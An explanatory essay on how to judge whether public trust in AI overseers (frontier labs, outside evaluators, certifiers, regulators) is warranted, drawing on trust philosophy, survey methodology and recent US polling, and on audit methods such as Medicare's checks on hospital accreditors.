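# Measuring whether public trust in AI oversight institutions is warranted

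## What it means for trust in an overseer to be warranted

Public trust in AI oversight is people's willingness to rely on the bodies that check AI systems and the companies that build them. These overseers include regulators, certifiers, outside evaluators, and AI companies when they test their own products. Most people cannot repeat the checks, so they have to decide whether to accept the results. Their trust is warranted when it matches how well the overseer does its job and is based on evidence of that performance. A survey can show how much people trust an overseer, but whether high trust is good or low trust is bad depends on whether the overseer deserves it. Judging whether trust is warranted therefore requires facts about both the public and the overseer, and a way to compare them.

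### From the lab to the public

A parent's twelve-year-old wants to use a chatbot for homework. The company behind it says that it has tested the model and that children can use it safely. The parent can try the chatbot, but this reveals very little about whether it is safe. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a parent who tries fifty has about a 99.5% chance of seeing no problem, and the company may replace the model next month. So the parent relies on other people's checks.

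The earliest of these come from the frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. It tests its models before release and decides whether the results are good enough. The lab knows the model best, but it also earns the most from releasing it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, calls such internal governance necessary but fragile, because a company can cut it back when its priorities shift and outsiders will hardly notice.

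Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, run their own tests or review the labs' tests. They mostly depend on the labs for access to the models, and they cannot block a release.

Certifiers are usually private bodies that charge applicants a fee to attest that a product or organisation meets a standard. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate for this standard is evidence about a company's procedures, and only indirectly about what its chatbot will tell a child.

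Regulators are public authorities with legal powers to demand information and impose penalties. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. A regulator may do some testing itself, but it also relies on documents from the labs and on the work of evaluators and certifiers.

The parent sees only a badge, a headline or a line on the company's website. The parent may be relying on all four kinds of overseer at once without being able to name any of them or say what each one checked.

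### Trusting someone to do something

Most philosophers who write about trust treat it as a three-part relation, in which one party trusts another to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour whom you trust to water your plant but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, the parent might trust a regulator to fine a company that lies about its age checks, but doubt that its staff could tell whether a model would help a stranger build a weapon. Asking people only whether they trust the regulator does not separate these two judgments.

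Trust in an overseer is a person's willingness to rely on it for a particular task without checking its work. Trustworthiness is how competent, honest and impartial the overseer actually is at that task, whatever anyone thinks of it. General confidence is the attitude people report when a pollster asks about "the government" or "technology companies" without specifying a task. It can differ from trust in a particular case. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that someone may have little trust in bank managers but a great deal in one bank manager.

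Reliance is also different from trust. A parent whose child's school requires the chatbot relies on the lab's tests even if she doesn't trust them. Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of the main answers. Annette Baier says that the truster counts on the other party's goodwill. Katherine Hawley says that the other party has made a commitment, which is why we can feel betrayed by a broken promise but only disappointed by a broken shelf. Hawley's answer seems to suit institutions better, because it is hard to say what goodwill an agency has towards a stranger, but an evaluator that publishes a verdict has clearly made a commitment.

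The political theorist Russell Hardin doubted that citizens can trust a government at all. He held that trusting people means believing they have their own reasons to take one's interests to heart, and that citizens know far too little about officials to judge that. *Finding Trust in Government* answers that people can trust a government without working out its representatives' interests. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, concedes that trust in government may be overrated but thinks that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. The disagreement matters little for measurement, because even if a follower of Hardin says that the parent has "confidence" in the regulator, we can still ask whether that confidence is well placed.

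AI also creates confusion about who or what is being trusted. Angel (2026) observes in *The Legal Life of Trust* that AI policy has used the phrase "trustworthy AI" to shift trust from institutions to the AI system itself. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) stress in *Conditional Values*, a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. For example, a person who has found a chatbot reliable for a year has some evidence about the chatbot but almost none about the regulator.

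### Norris's four combinations

*In Praise of Skepticism* (Norris, 2022) uses a four-cell table to compare whether people trust a government with whether that government is trustworthy. Norris judges trustworthiness by competency, integrity and impartiality, all of which also apply to AI oversight. A competent evaluator runs tests that find dangerous behaviour, an honest one reports what the tests found, and an impartial one holds every lab to the same standard, including the lab whose cooperation it needs next year.

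| | The overseer deserves trust for this task | The overseer does not deserve trust for this task |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Sceptical trust: a hospital buys an AI tool for reading scans because a regulator with a good record of catching faulty ones has cleared it | Credulous trust: a Dutch family assumes that the tax authority has made sure its fraud-detection algorithm is fair |
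| **The person does not trust it** | Cynical mistrust: a parent dismisses an evaluator's report as company publicity, although the evaluator's earlier findings have held up | Sceptical mistrust: a buyer ignores the badge of a certifier that approves every company that pays |

The Dutch example is real, and the other three are invented. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance* (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to spot fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm turned out to be biased against ethnic minorities and people on lower incomes, and it violated privacy laws.

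*Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, by Stoker, Jennings and Norris, contains an earlier version of the table, with "compliant" where Norris later wrote "credulous". Both versions imply that falling trust is a problem only where it moves people into the wrong cell. Credulous trust lets bad systems through unwatched. Cynical mistrust can be just as harmful, but the harm is easier to overlook because it consists largely of good things that people turn down. O'Neill's example is the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and left their own and other people's children exposed to measles.

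The table simplifies trust and trustworthiness, which both come in degrees. The same overseer can sit in different cells for different tasks or virtues. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, notes that one can trust a body's competence and distrust its integrity. The bottom row also combines people who distrust an evaluator with people who have never heard of it, and the second group may be larger.

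### Why a correct guess is not enough

Trust in an overseer is warranted only if it would have been different had the evidence about the overseer been different. Suppose two parents trust the same very good evaluator, one because she has read an independent account of how its past warnings turned out, and the other because she likes its logo. The second parent would also have trusted a bad evaluator with a nice logo, and she will go on trusting this one if its work gets worse. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, describe the same problem from the overseer's side. If a trustworthy institution has no reliable way to signal that it is trustworthy, people have to guess or rely on themselves, and the institution gets no credit for its good work. They reserve the term "rich trustworthiness" for institutions that both deserve trust in some field and can reliably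 show which field that is.

The most direct evidence is the overseer's track record, meaning how its past decisions compare with what later proved true of the things it judged, but this evidence is hard to get. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to gain anything from it. The news reports scandals but not ordinary competent work, and a handful of vivid cases, good or bad, cannot show what an institution is generally like. Other people's trust cannot substitute for a track record either. O'Neill rejects the marketing claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, and an opinion poll about an AI regulator is the same kind of evidence as those sales.

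Safeguards and penalties are another kind of evidence. In Norris's account, people judge an agent by its past performance and by the "guardrails" that deter dishonesty and corruption. Hardin's worry about officials' unknown interests is also a reason to look at safeguards, since a citizen who knows nothing about an agency's staff can still know that anyone there who hides a test result will lose their job. That is a reason to expect honesty, but it is little evidence of skill, since the threat of a fine does not make anyone better at detecting a deceptive model. Incentives can also encourage the wrong behavior. O'Neill gives the example of a school assessment system so powerful that it distorts the teaching it is supposed to measure. Similarly, an AI evaluator that expects to lose access to a lab's next model if it publishes a harsh report has an incentive to soften its findings.

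Most people will get their evidence from intermediaries, and Alfano and Huijts give the most exact account of how this kind of trust works. A person trusts an institution through an intermediary when the person trusts the intermediary in a certain field, the intermediary trusts the institution in that field, and the person trusts the intermediary's judgement about who is trustworthy there. This gives the person some reason to trust the institution, though other reasons can outweigh it. Short chains of trust are more reliable than long ones. If each of three links is sound 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole chain is sound only 73% of the time.

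This account is hard to apply to AI oversight for two reasons. First, it requires the field to stay the same along the chain. A regulator may rightly trust an evaluator to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but the parent, hearing that the model "passed safety testing", may take this as a verdict on what it says to children. The parent's conclusion is then unfounded even though every party in the chain is trustworthy. Second, links that look much alike from the outside can differ in kind. An evaluator that runs its own tests may catch the lab's mistakes, while one that only passes on the lab's results adds another place where things can go wrong.

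People must also be able to use the evidence. O'Neill argues that systems of accountability should both give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts a basis for placing or refusing trust, and that they can do the first while failing at the second. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and may end up trusting their doctors less than if they had been given a simple and honest account. Hundreds of pages of published test results from a lab are of some use to experts, but of very little use to the parent unless someone trustworthy reads them on the parent's behalf.

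We can trust an overseer and still check it from time to time, as long as we don't check each piece of its work. For institutions, this seems the only sensible arrangement. A parent who looks into an evaluator's record, for example, is not repeating the evaluator's tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does note that, past a certain point, the more we monitor people the less we trust them.

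Whether trust is warranted depends on the evidence available to people, so a public that misjudges AI overseers is not necessarily foolish and may have lacked better evidence. Alfano and Huijts stress that groups whom an institution has neglected or betrayed can reasonably distrust it, and that an institution that has since reformed may struggle to show them that it has changed. *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), a review of Norris's book of the same title, similarly objects to the word "credulous" because people who accept what they hear about their government are hardly gullible when the state controls the media. "Credulous" and "cynical" are best used to describe a mismatch between trust and merit, without settling whether anyone is to blame.

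### More trust, or better-placed trust

Much writing on AI assumes that public trust should rise, usually because trust encourages adoption. The trade publication Computing's *Breaking the doom loop* presents rebuilding trust as the only path to sustainable use of AI, and the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* lists public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviews. A better argument, at least for overseers, is about legitimacy. *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance* (2025) holds that new technology cannot be governed effectively without public trust. The political scientist Margaret Levi, in *Trustworthy Government*, writes that without trust people do not comply, as some groups did not with COVID safety rules. Even a competent regulator's warning about a dangerous AI product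 is useless if nobody believes it.

Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object that studies of citizens' attitudes are full of "levers" for raising trust in AI but pay little attention to whether the systems merit it. They call the likely result "manufactured trust" and argue that fairness and accountability require some "healthy skepticism", though they accept that blanket distrust can undermine public governance. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, add that good design alone should not win over the people a system affects if they have good reason to think someone is using it against their interests. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill writes, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life."

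The camps overlap a good deal in practice. Levi says that willing compliance requires demonstrated competence, which is close to what Busuioc and Maggetti want. They disagree when trust is easier to raise than to deserve, and there is some evidence that it can be. Alfano and Huijts describe an experiment on carbon capture and storage in which people rated factual information more highly when told that an oil company and an environmental group had produced it together than when told that it came from a single organisation. Alfano and Huijts see merit in such partnerships, since partners with different interests check each other's text, but in the experiment the label alone raised the ratings. An AI lab that put a respected name next to its own on a safety report might get much the same benefit without running any extra tests, and anyone whose goal is more trust would have to count that as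 a success.

Matching trust to merit is therefore the better aim, but it creates a problem for AI, where many overseers are only a few years old. A new overseer has no results to show, so nobody can yet have much warrant for trusting it, and if everyone holds back, it may never build a record. Alfano and Huijts suggest that people who can bear a small loss extend a little trust to find out what the other party is like. That works for a company trying out a new certifier on a minor product. It helps the parent much less, because the parent has one child and no easy way of learning whether the certifier was right.

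## How public trust in AI overseers is measured

Measuring how much the parent trusts these overseers is easier than measuring whether her trust is warranted, because a pollster can ask her. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI throughout 2026, and the answers seem to conflict. In one poll, the government rated well above an AI company as a judge of safety, while in a poll from the year before, AI companies rated higher than federal agencies. We have to check whether the pollsters asked about the same thing before concluding that the public is confused.

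### The parts of a survey question

Surveys measure trust in an overseer by asking a sample of people how much they trust a named body, usually to do a particular task, and giving them a set of answers to choose from. A typical example is *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February, and asked how much confidence people had "in the U.S. government to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Of those surveyed, 1% answered "a great deal", 4% "quite a bit", 20% "some", 41% "not too much" and 26% "none", while 7% were not sure.

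"The U.S. government" in this question could mean Congress, the president, or an agency with inspectors, and people rate these differently. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), based on 2,036 interviews in August and September 2025, found that 42% trusted federal agencies on AI and 35% trusted elected officials in Washington. In its summary, Fathom, which favours independent verification of AI, gave the lower figure as the share who trust "the federal government".

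Some polls measure trust in AI leaders without specifying what people trust them to do. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports trust in "the leaders of AI companies", and YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), from November, also uses a general rating. This general confidence can differ from trust in a lab's safety testing.

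The answer scale determines what counts as trust. A quarter of Americans trust the government to regulate AI if "some" confidence is enough, and 5% do if it isn't. Other pollsters don't ask how much people trust an overseer. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October survey in which people picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, so a body that everyone ranked fourth would have scored zero. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes a survey that asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe", the US government or Anthropic, the maker of Claude, while the two were in dispute over a new model. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys asking whether the government had done "too little",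 "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI, which is a question about policy more than trust.

The February survey by Gottfried and colleagues has a margin of error of 1.6 points, but this covers only random sampling error, not bias from who agrees to take part. The survey used a standing panel. About 12% of the people approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active by February, and 87% of the members sampled completed the questionnaire, which gives an overall response rate of about 3%. Weighting by age or education corrects for this only if the people who joined think like people of similar age or education who declined. This is doubtful for trust, since someone who distrusts institutions has a reason to ignore a letter from one, so even a careful poll may overstate trust. The problem is probably worse for Rutgers'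 *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which uses an online sample with demographic quotas instead of random selection.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles several international polls, including one that Ipsos ran in 30 countries in spring 2025. The table shows its figures beside the American results from 2026.

| Overseer named | What people judged | Result | Survey |
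|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Regulating the use of AI effectively | 25% at least some confidence, 67% little or none | Gottfried and colleagues, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults |
| "The government" | How much it has done to regulate AI | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 17 February–20 March 2026, 1,330 adults |
| US government or Anthropic | Determining whether the disputed model is safe | 30% government, 14% Anthropic, 56% not familiar enough to say | Verasight, June 2026, 1,690 adults |
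| People's own government | Regulating AI responsibly | 54% on average, 81% in Singapore, 31% in the US | Stanford HAI, using Ipsos data, 21 March–4 April 2025, 23,216 adults |
| US companies | Developing and using AI responsibly | 33% at least some confidence, 59% little or none | Gottfried and colleagues, as above |
| Leaders of AI companies | No task | 24% a lot or some trust, 74% not so much or none | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
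| AI companies | Regulating AI | 21% put them in their top three | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| A new federal agency for AI | Regulating AI | 33% put it in their top three | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| Independent experts outside government and industry | Regulating AI | 48% put them in their top three | Navigator Research, October 2026 |

No row covers a named evaluator, such as METR, or a named certifier. Independent experts rank highest in Navigator's list, but we don't know which experts people had in mind, and the new federal agency does not exist. Neither has a track record that could make this trust warranted or unwarranted. Trust in existing bodies is also hard to assess, because poll answers and error rates have no common scale.

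### Government or companies?

Verasight's respondents preferred the US government to Anthropic by about two to one. Nine months earlier, Fathom had people rate each body separately on whether they trusted it "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Technology companies developing AI scored 50% and federal agencies 42%.

Opinion could have reversed in the nine months between the two surveys, but Gottfried and colleagues polled in between, in February, and also had people rate each body separately. They found that 33% had at least some confidence in companies and 25% in the government. Companies led by eight points in both this survey and Fathom's, although Fathom's figures were all 17 points higher. The answer scales don't explain that gap. Fathom counted two of four answers as trust, whereas the February survey counted three of five as at least some confidence, which should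 have made the February figures higher. The surveys also differ in their samples, their tasks and whether they used the word "trust" or "confidence". Whatever caused the gap affected the figures for both bodies equally and didn't change their order.

Verasight's question differs in more important ways. Respondents had to choose, Anthropic stood in for the whole industry, and the task was to judge a model that Anthropic itself had made. The choice of company probably doesn't explain the government's lead. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies in general, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Navigator's respondents also preferred a new federal agency to AI companies as the regulator of AI. People seem to trust companies a little more to build AI carefully and much less to judge the result.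 The parent could reasonably think that the lab knows best how to make a chatbot safe and still not want the lab to be the one judging it.

So wording could explain the reversal, but these comparisons don't prove it, because the format, the body and the task all change at once. A split-sample experiment, in which a pollster randomly splits one sample in half and gives each half a different version of the same question, would settle it. Verasight ran one in its June survey on a different subject, a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. According to *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026), support was 69% when the question did not mention the proposal's author and 64% when it named Senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%.

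Wording affects the level of trust even more than it affects the order. In November 2025, less than three months after Fathom's survey, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted or distrusted technology companies to "adequately prioritize safety" (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Apparently 12% trusted them and 70% distrusted them. Fathom had found 50% trust, made up of 20% who trusted the companies "a lot" and 30% who trusted them "some". If everyone who answered "some" had been forced to choose and had chosen distrust, Fathom's result would have been 20% trust and 72% distrust, which is close to Demand Progress' result. The middle answer, rather than a fall in trust, could therefore explain most of the gap between the two polls.

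Polls on trust in the government also disagree. Stanford HAI cites two from spring 2025, in which 31% (Ipsos) and 44% (Pew) of Americans trusted their government on AI. On the question used by Gottfried and colleagues, 29% had at least some confidence in August 2024 and 25% did in February 2026. It is much more likely that the questions differ and trust declined slightly than that all four figures reflect real differences in opinion. That would mean trust jumped and then collapsed within 18 months, and that two pollsters found publics with different views in the same spring.

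Polls are of little use for tracking change unless they repeat the same question. Quinnipiac's 24% is less than half of Fathom's 50% from a year earlier, on a similar four-point scale, but one poll asked about "leaders of AI companies" and the other about the companies themselves. Part of the gap may still reflect a real decline, since Gallup (2026) finds Americans less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

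### What the answers mix together

Many people have no opinion to report. In Verasight's survey, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the dispute to judge. When Verasight first wrote up the results in June, it left out this figure and reported only that twice as many Americans trusted the government as trusted Anthropic. That ratio is correct, but it describes fewer than half of the respondents.

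The 56% is not surprising given how few people know the companies. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies on a list they had heard of. At least 92% had heard of each of the largest technology firms, but only 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Recognizing a name on a list also takes very little knowledge. Presumably far fewer voters would recognize METR, which sells nothing to the public.

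Alvarez and colleagues also included an invented company called Moros in the list, and 1.8% claimed to know it. Pollsters could check answers about trust the same way. If 20% of people said they trusted an invented evaluator, very little of a real but obscure evaluator's 25% would be due to the evaluator itself. Without such a check, or at least a prominent "don't know" option, a poll records ignorance as mild trust or mild distrust.

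Other answers express satisfaction with policy. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the share saying that the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% in February and March and 68% in June and July, a change well within the margin of error. Someone who says "too little" may think that the regulator is incompetent, or that it does good work and should be given more to do. Answers also reflect approval of the people in office. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November Reuters-Ipsos poll of registered voters, of whom 26% approved. When asked about "the U.S. government", some of these voters will answer about the president.

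People can also trust a regulator in one way and distrust it in another. In Verasight's survey, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. In the February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both samples represent the same public, and opinion held steady from February to June, then at least 47% of Americans (80 plus 67, minus 100) hold both views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) similarly reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

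This can be consistent. A person may want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model but doubt that its staff would recognise one, or may doubt the government but doubt the companies more. On a single scale from trust to distrust, she has to pick something in the middle, as would someone with no feelings on the subject. Separate questions about competence, honesty and impartiality would distinguish the two, as would asking separately about reasons for trust and reasons for distrust.

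A single question also measures each person's view imprecisely. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart, and published the correlation between their first and second answers for four questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The correlations ranged from 0.55, for views on local data centres, to 0.66, for how often people used AI. None of the four questions was about trust, and some people will have really changed their minds, but answers to a trust question are unlikely to be much more stable. This noise makes real relationships look weaker. In the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of the question's reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.50 between people's trust in an overseer and their knowledge of its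 record would appear as 0.39. Asking several questions and averaging the answers reduces the problem.

Results for small subgroups require particular caution. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's full results for the same spring survey, 61% of independents said "too little", but its press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, gives 72%. The difference is probably in how people without a clear party were classified. The full results include only 162 independents, so the margin of error is about ten points.

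Finally, people may not answer frankly. The gap between Singapore's 81% and America's 31% could mean that Singapore regulates AI much better. It could also mean that some respondents were reluctant to criticise their government to a stranger, or that people in some countries agree more readily with pollsters' statements. Stanford HAI notes that the Southeast Asian countries with the most trust in their governments on AI are also among the most excited about AI, so the answers may partly reflect a general good mood.

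Survey researchers use list experiments to ask sensitive questions. Suppose 1,000 people see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, while another 1,000 see the same four plus "I trust the government to regulate AI". Nobody reveals which statements they accept. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, then about 60% accept the extra statement, and a direct poll showing 81% would overstate trust by about 21 points because of politeness or fear. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, though, the margin of error is roughly nine points, several times that of a direct question put to all 2,000.

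### Party loyalty

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* provides the clearest sign that people's answers about trust can depend on something other than the overseer. It compares answers to the same questions in August 2024, under President Biden, and February 2026, under President Trump.

| Share with little or no confidence | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
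| In the US government, Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| In the US government, Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| In the US government, all adults | 62% | 67% |
| In US companies, Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| In US companies, Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| In US companies, all adults | 59% | 59% |

Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it. The overall figure for the government rose only five points because the parties moved in opposite directions, and the figure for companies did not change.

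One explanation is that people trust whichever government their own party runs. If they were judging how well the regulator finds faults in AI systems, trust should have moved in the same direction in both parties. The timing also suggests partisanship. According to The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in a Pew survey from March 2025 had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. The question was worded differently, but Republicans were already more trusting about two months after Trump took office, before anyone could have seen results.

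On the other hand, a change of president changes policy, and "effectively" can mean different things to people with different aims. A Democrat who wants strict testing and a Republican who wants few obstacles could both be well informed about the same agency and reach opposite conclusions. The figures for companies are harder to explain this way, because the partisan gap grew from one point to 12 even though the election didn't change who ran the companies. Even so, the poll can't rule out that Democrats and Republicans were reacting to closer ties between technology companies and the new administration.

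Party only partly explains the lack of confidence, since majorities in both parties lacked confidence in both bodies in 2026. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) likewise reports that distrust of Big Tech runs across party lines. In Annenberg's spring survey, people judged whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. Their answers differed least by party on AI regulation, but 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans still said she would have done better on it.

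A pollster could reduce the influence of party by asking about a specific agency and a narrow task, such as checking whether a lab's test results are accurate. If trust in that agency still reversed when the presidency changed hands, while its staff and methods stayed the same, party would explain the reversal much better than performance.

### What people do

Many Americans use AI but tell pollsters that they have little faith in anyone responsible for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots, although 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, and daily use rose from 14% to 21%. YouGov polled 1,287 adults in December 2025 and concluded that greater exposure had not led to greater trust. If trust is a willingness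 to rely on someone, these people's use of AI could be read as trust in its oversight, despite what they tell pollsters.

Using a chatbot, however, is at most evidence of trust in the chatbot. A person who asks one for a recipe isn't relying on anyone's safety tests, because a bad recipe does little harm and she will notice it herself. Use seems to fall as the stakes rise. In the February survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support, although fewer people need medical advice or emotional support. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for work, and some of them may have had little choice.

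Most heavy users of AI think it is regulated too little, so confidence in its oversight is probably not why they use it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Navigator found that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents.

Not using AI is just as hard to interpret. Among people who did not use chatbots, Gottfried and colleagues found that the major reasons included lack of interest (60%), worries about personal information (54%), doubts about accuracy (45%) and not knowing how to use them (29%). Counting non-users would therefore considerably overstate distrust of AI, and it would be an even worse measure of distrust of regulators.

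Comparisons between countries seem to show a closer link between trust and use. Stanford HAI describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% of employees regularly used AI at work, and trust in AI was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half did, and 40% to 48% trusted AI. But employers in the high-use countries also gave more support for AI, and the online sample in Nigeria was unusually urban and well educated. Differences between countries don't necessarily mean that a person who comes to trust AI more will use it more, or the reverse.

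Behaviour reveals trust in an overseer only if people know about its verdict, have a real alternative, and stand to lose something if the verdict is wrong. If parents paid extra for a chatbot that a particular evaluator had passed, or deleted one after a regulator's warning, they would be relying on that body in a way that opinion polls cannot measure. Even then, a researcher would have to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of its source, since some parents will delete a chatbot after hearing a frightening story about it from anyone. One way would be to show similar groups of parents the same warning attributed to different bodies, one of them invented, and compare how many in each group act on it.

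## How an overseer's track record is measured

An overseer's track record is harder to measure than the public's trust in it, because someone has to find out the truth about the products or companies the overseer judged, and this usually isn't done. American health care is a rare exception. For decades, until 2020, the government commissioned its own inspections of hospitals that private accreditors had just inspected, and published how often the accreditors had missed serious problems.

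### The four outcomes of a decision

An overseer that approves or rejects AI models can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The model is deficient | The model is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer passes it** | Miss | Correct pass |
| **The overseer rejects it** | Catch | False alarm |

The miss rate is the share of truly deficient cases that the overseer passed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that it rejected. We need both because an overseer with no skill can get a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by passing everything. False alarms also do harm. If a regulator blocks a sound tool for reading scans, some patients get a later diagnosis.

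Both rates depend on where we draw the line between sound and deficient models. An evaluator might catch every model that gives full instructions for making a weapon and miss most of those that give only useful hints.

The parent, however, wants to know the chance that an approved chatbot is deficient, which also depends on how many applicants are deficient. Suppose an overseer has a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are deficient, it passes 30 of those along with 810 sound ones, so 3.6% of approved chatbots are deficient. If 500 are deficient, it passes 150 of those along with 450 sound ones, so 25% of approved chatbots are deficient. The overseer is equally skilled in both cases, but the parent has much less reason to trust an approved chatbot in the second.

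### Finding the misses

An overseer's files record its decisions but not whether they were correct, so evidence of what it missed has to come from elsewhere. One source is re-inspection, in which someone independent checks cases the overseer has already judged. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers re-measured pollution at factories that private auditors had already visited. New York State auditors re-checked employers that New York City had reviewed under its law on hiring algorithms.

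Re-inspection uses real cases, but the second inspector also makes mistakes. Suppose 100 models are deficient. Half have obvious faults that any inspector finds, and half have subtle faults that each inspector finds only one time in five. The re-inspector finds 60 deficient models, of which the overseer had already caught 52, which suggests a miss rate of 13%. The overseer's true miss rate is 40%, but both inspectors missed most of the subtle faults, so those were never counted. A re-inspector who wrongly fails sound models makes the miss rate look too high, because the overseer's correct approvals are counted as misses.

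A seeded test avoids this problem, because the tester submits a deliberately faulty or fictitious case and knows the right answer in advance. American government auditors did this when they submitted invented products to the Energy Star labelling programme. A lab could train a model to have a hidden fault and ask an evaluator to find it. Testers can produce as many deficient cases as they need and measure false alarms by mixing in sound ones. But they can plant only faults they have thought of, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. An overseer that suspects a test will also look harder than usual. And a fictitious applicant has no long business relationship with a certifier, so the test won't show whether the certifier is lenient with its best customers.

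The third option is to track what happens to whatever the overseer approved. Later outcomes are closest to what the parent cares about, but they exist only for approved cases. If a regulator keeps a model off the market, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, so we can't tell correct rejections from false alarms. Deficient models that happen to cause no visible harm also look like correct approvals, which makes the overseer seem better than it is.

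### Medicare's checks on hospital accreditors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can have state inspectors check this or pay a private accreditor whose approval CMS accepts instead. In 2021, 82% of hospitals used an accreditor. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) reports that accreditors inspect more than 9,000 health care providers a year and describes their role as a "public trust" responsibility.

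To check health care accreditors, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had state inspectors fully inspect a sample of facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings for serious deficiencies, meaning those that substantially limit a facility's ability to give adequate care or that endanger patients.

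CMS summarised the results in a "rate of disparity". The regulation that defines it, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 488.1*, includes an example. State inspectors visit 200 facilities and find 60 with serious deficiencies that were probably there when the accreditor came. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at only 22 of the 60. The rate of disparity is (60 − 22)/200, or 19%.

The miss rate is 38/60, or 63%. The official rate is much lower because its denominator also includes the 140 facilities that were not deficient. It equals the miss rate times the share of facilities that are deficient (63% × 30% = 19%), so it can't exceed that share even if the accreditor misses every deficient facility.

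This mattered because CMS could act against most accreditors only when the rate reached 20%. *Medicare* (2004), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, gives the example of an accreditor that misses all 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79. Its rate would be 18%, which is below the threshold and so counts as satisfactory. A CMS official told the auditors that the agency had based the threshold on what it thought Congress would accept, not on evidence.

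A case much like GAO's example later occurred in fiscal year 2019, when state inspectors found serious deficiencies at six of 32 hospices. The accreditors had missed at least one serious deficiency at each of the six, and the official rate was 19% (six of 32).

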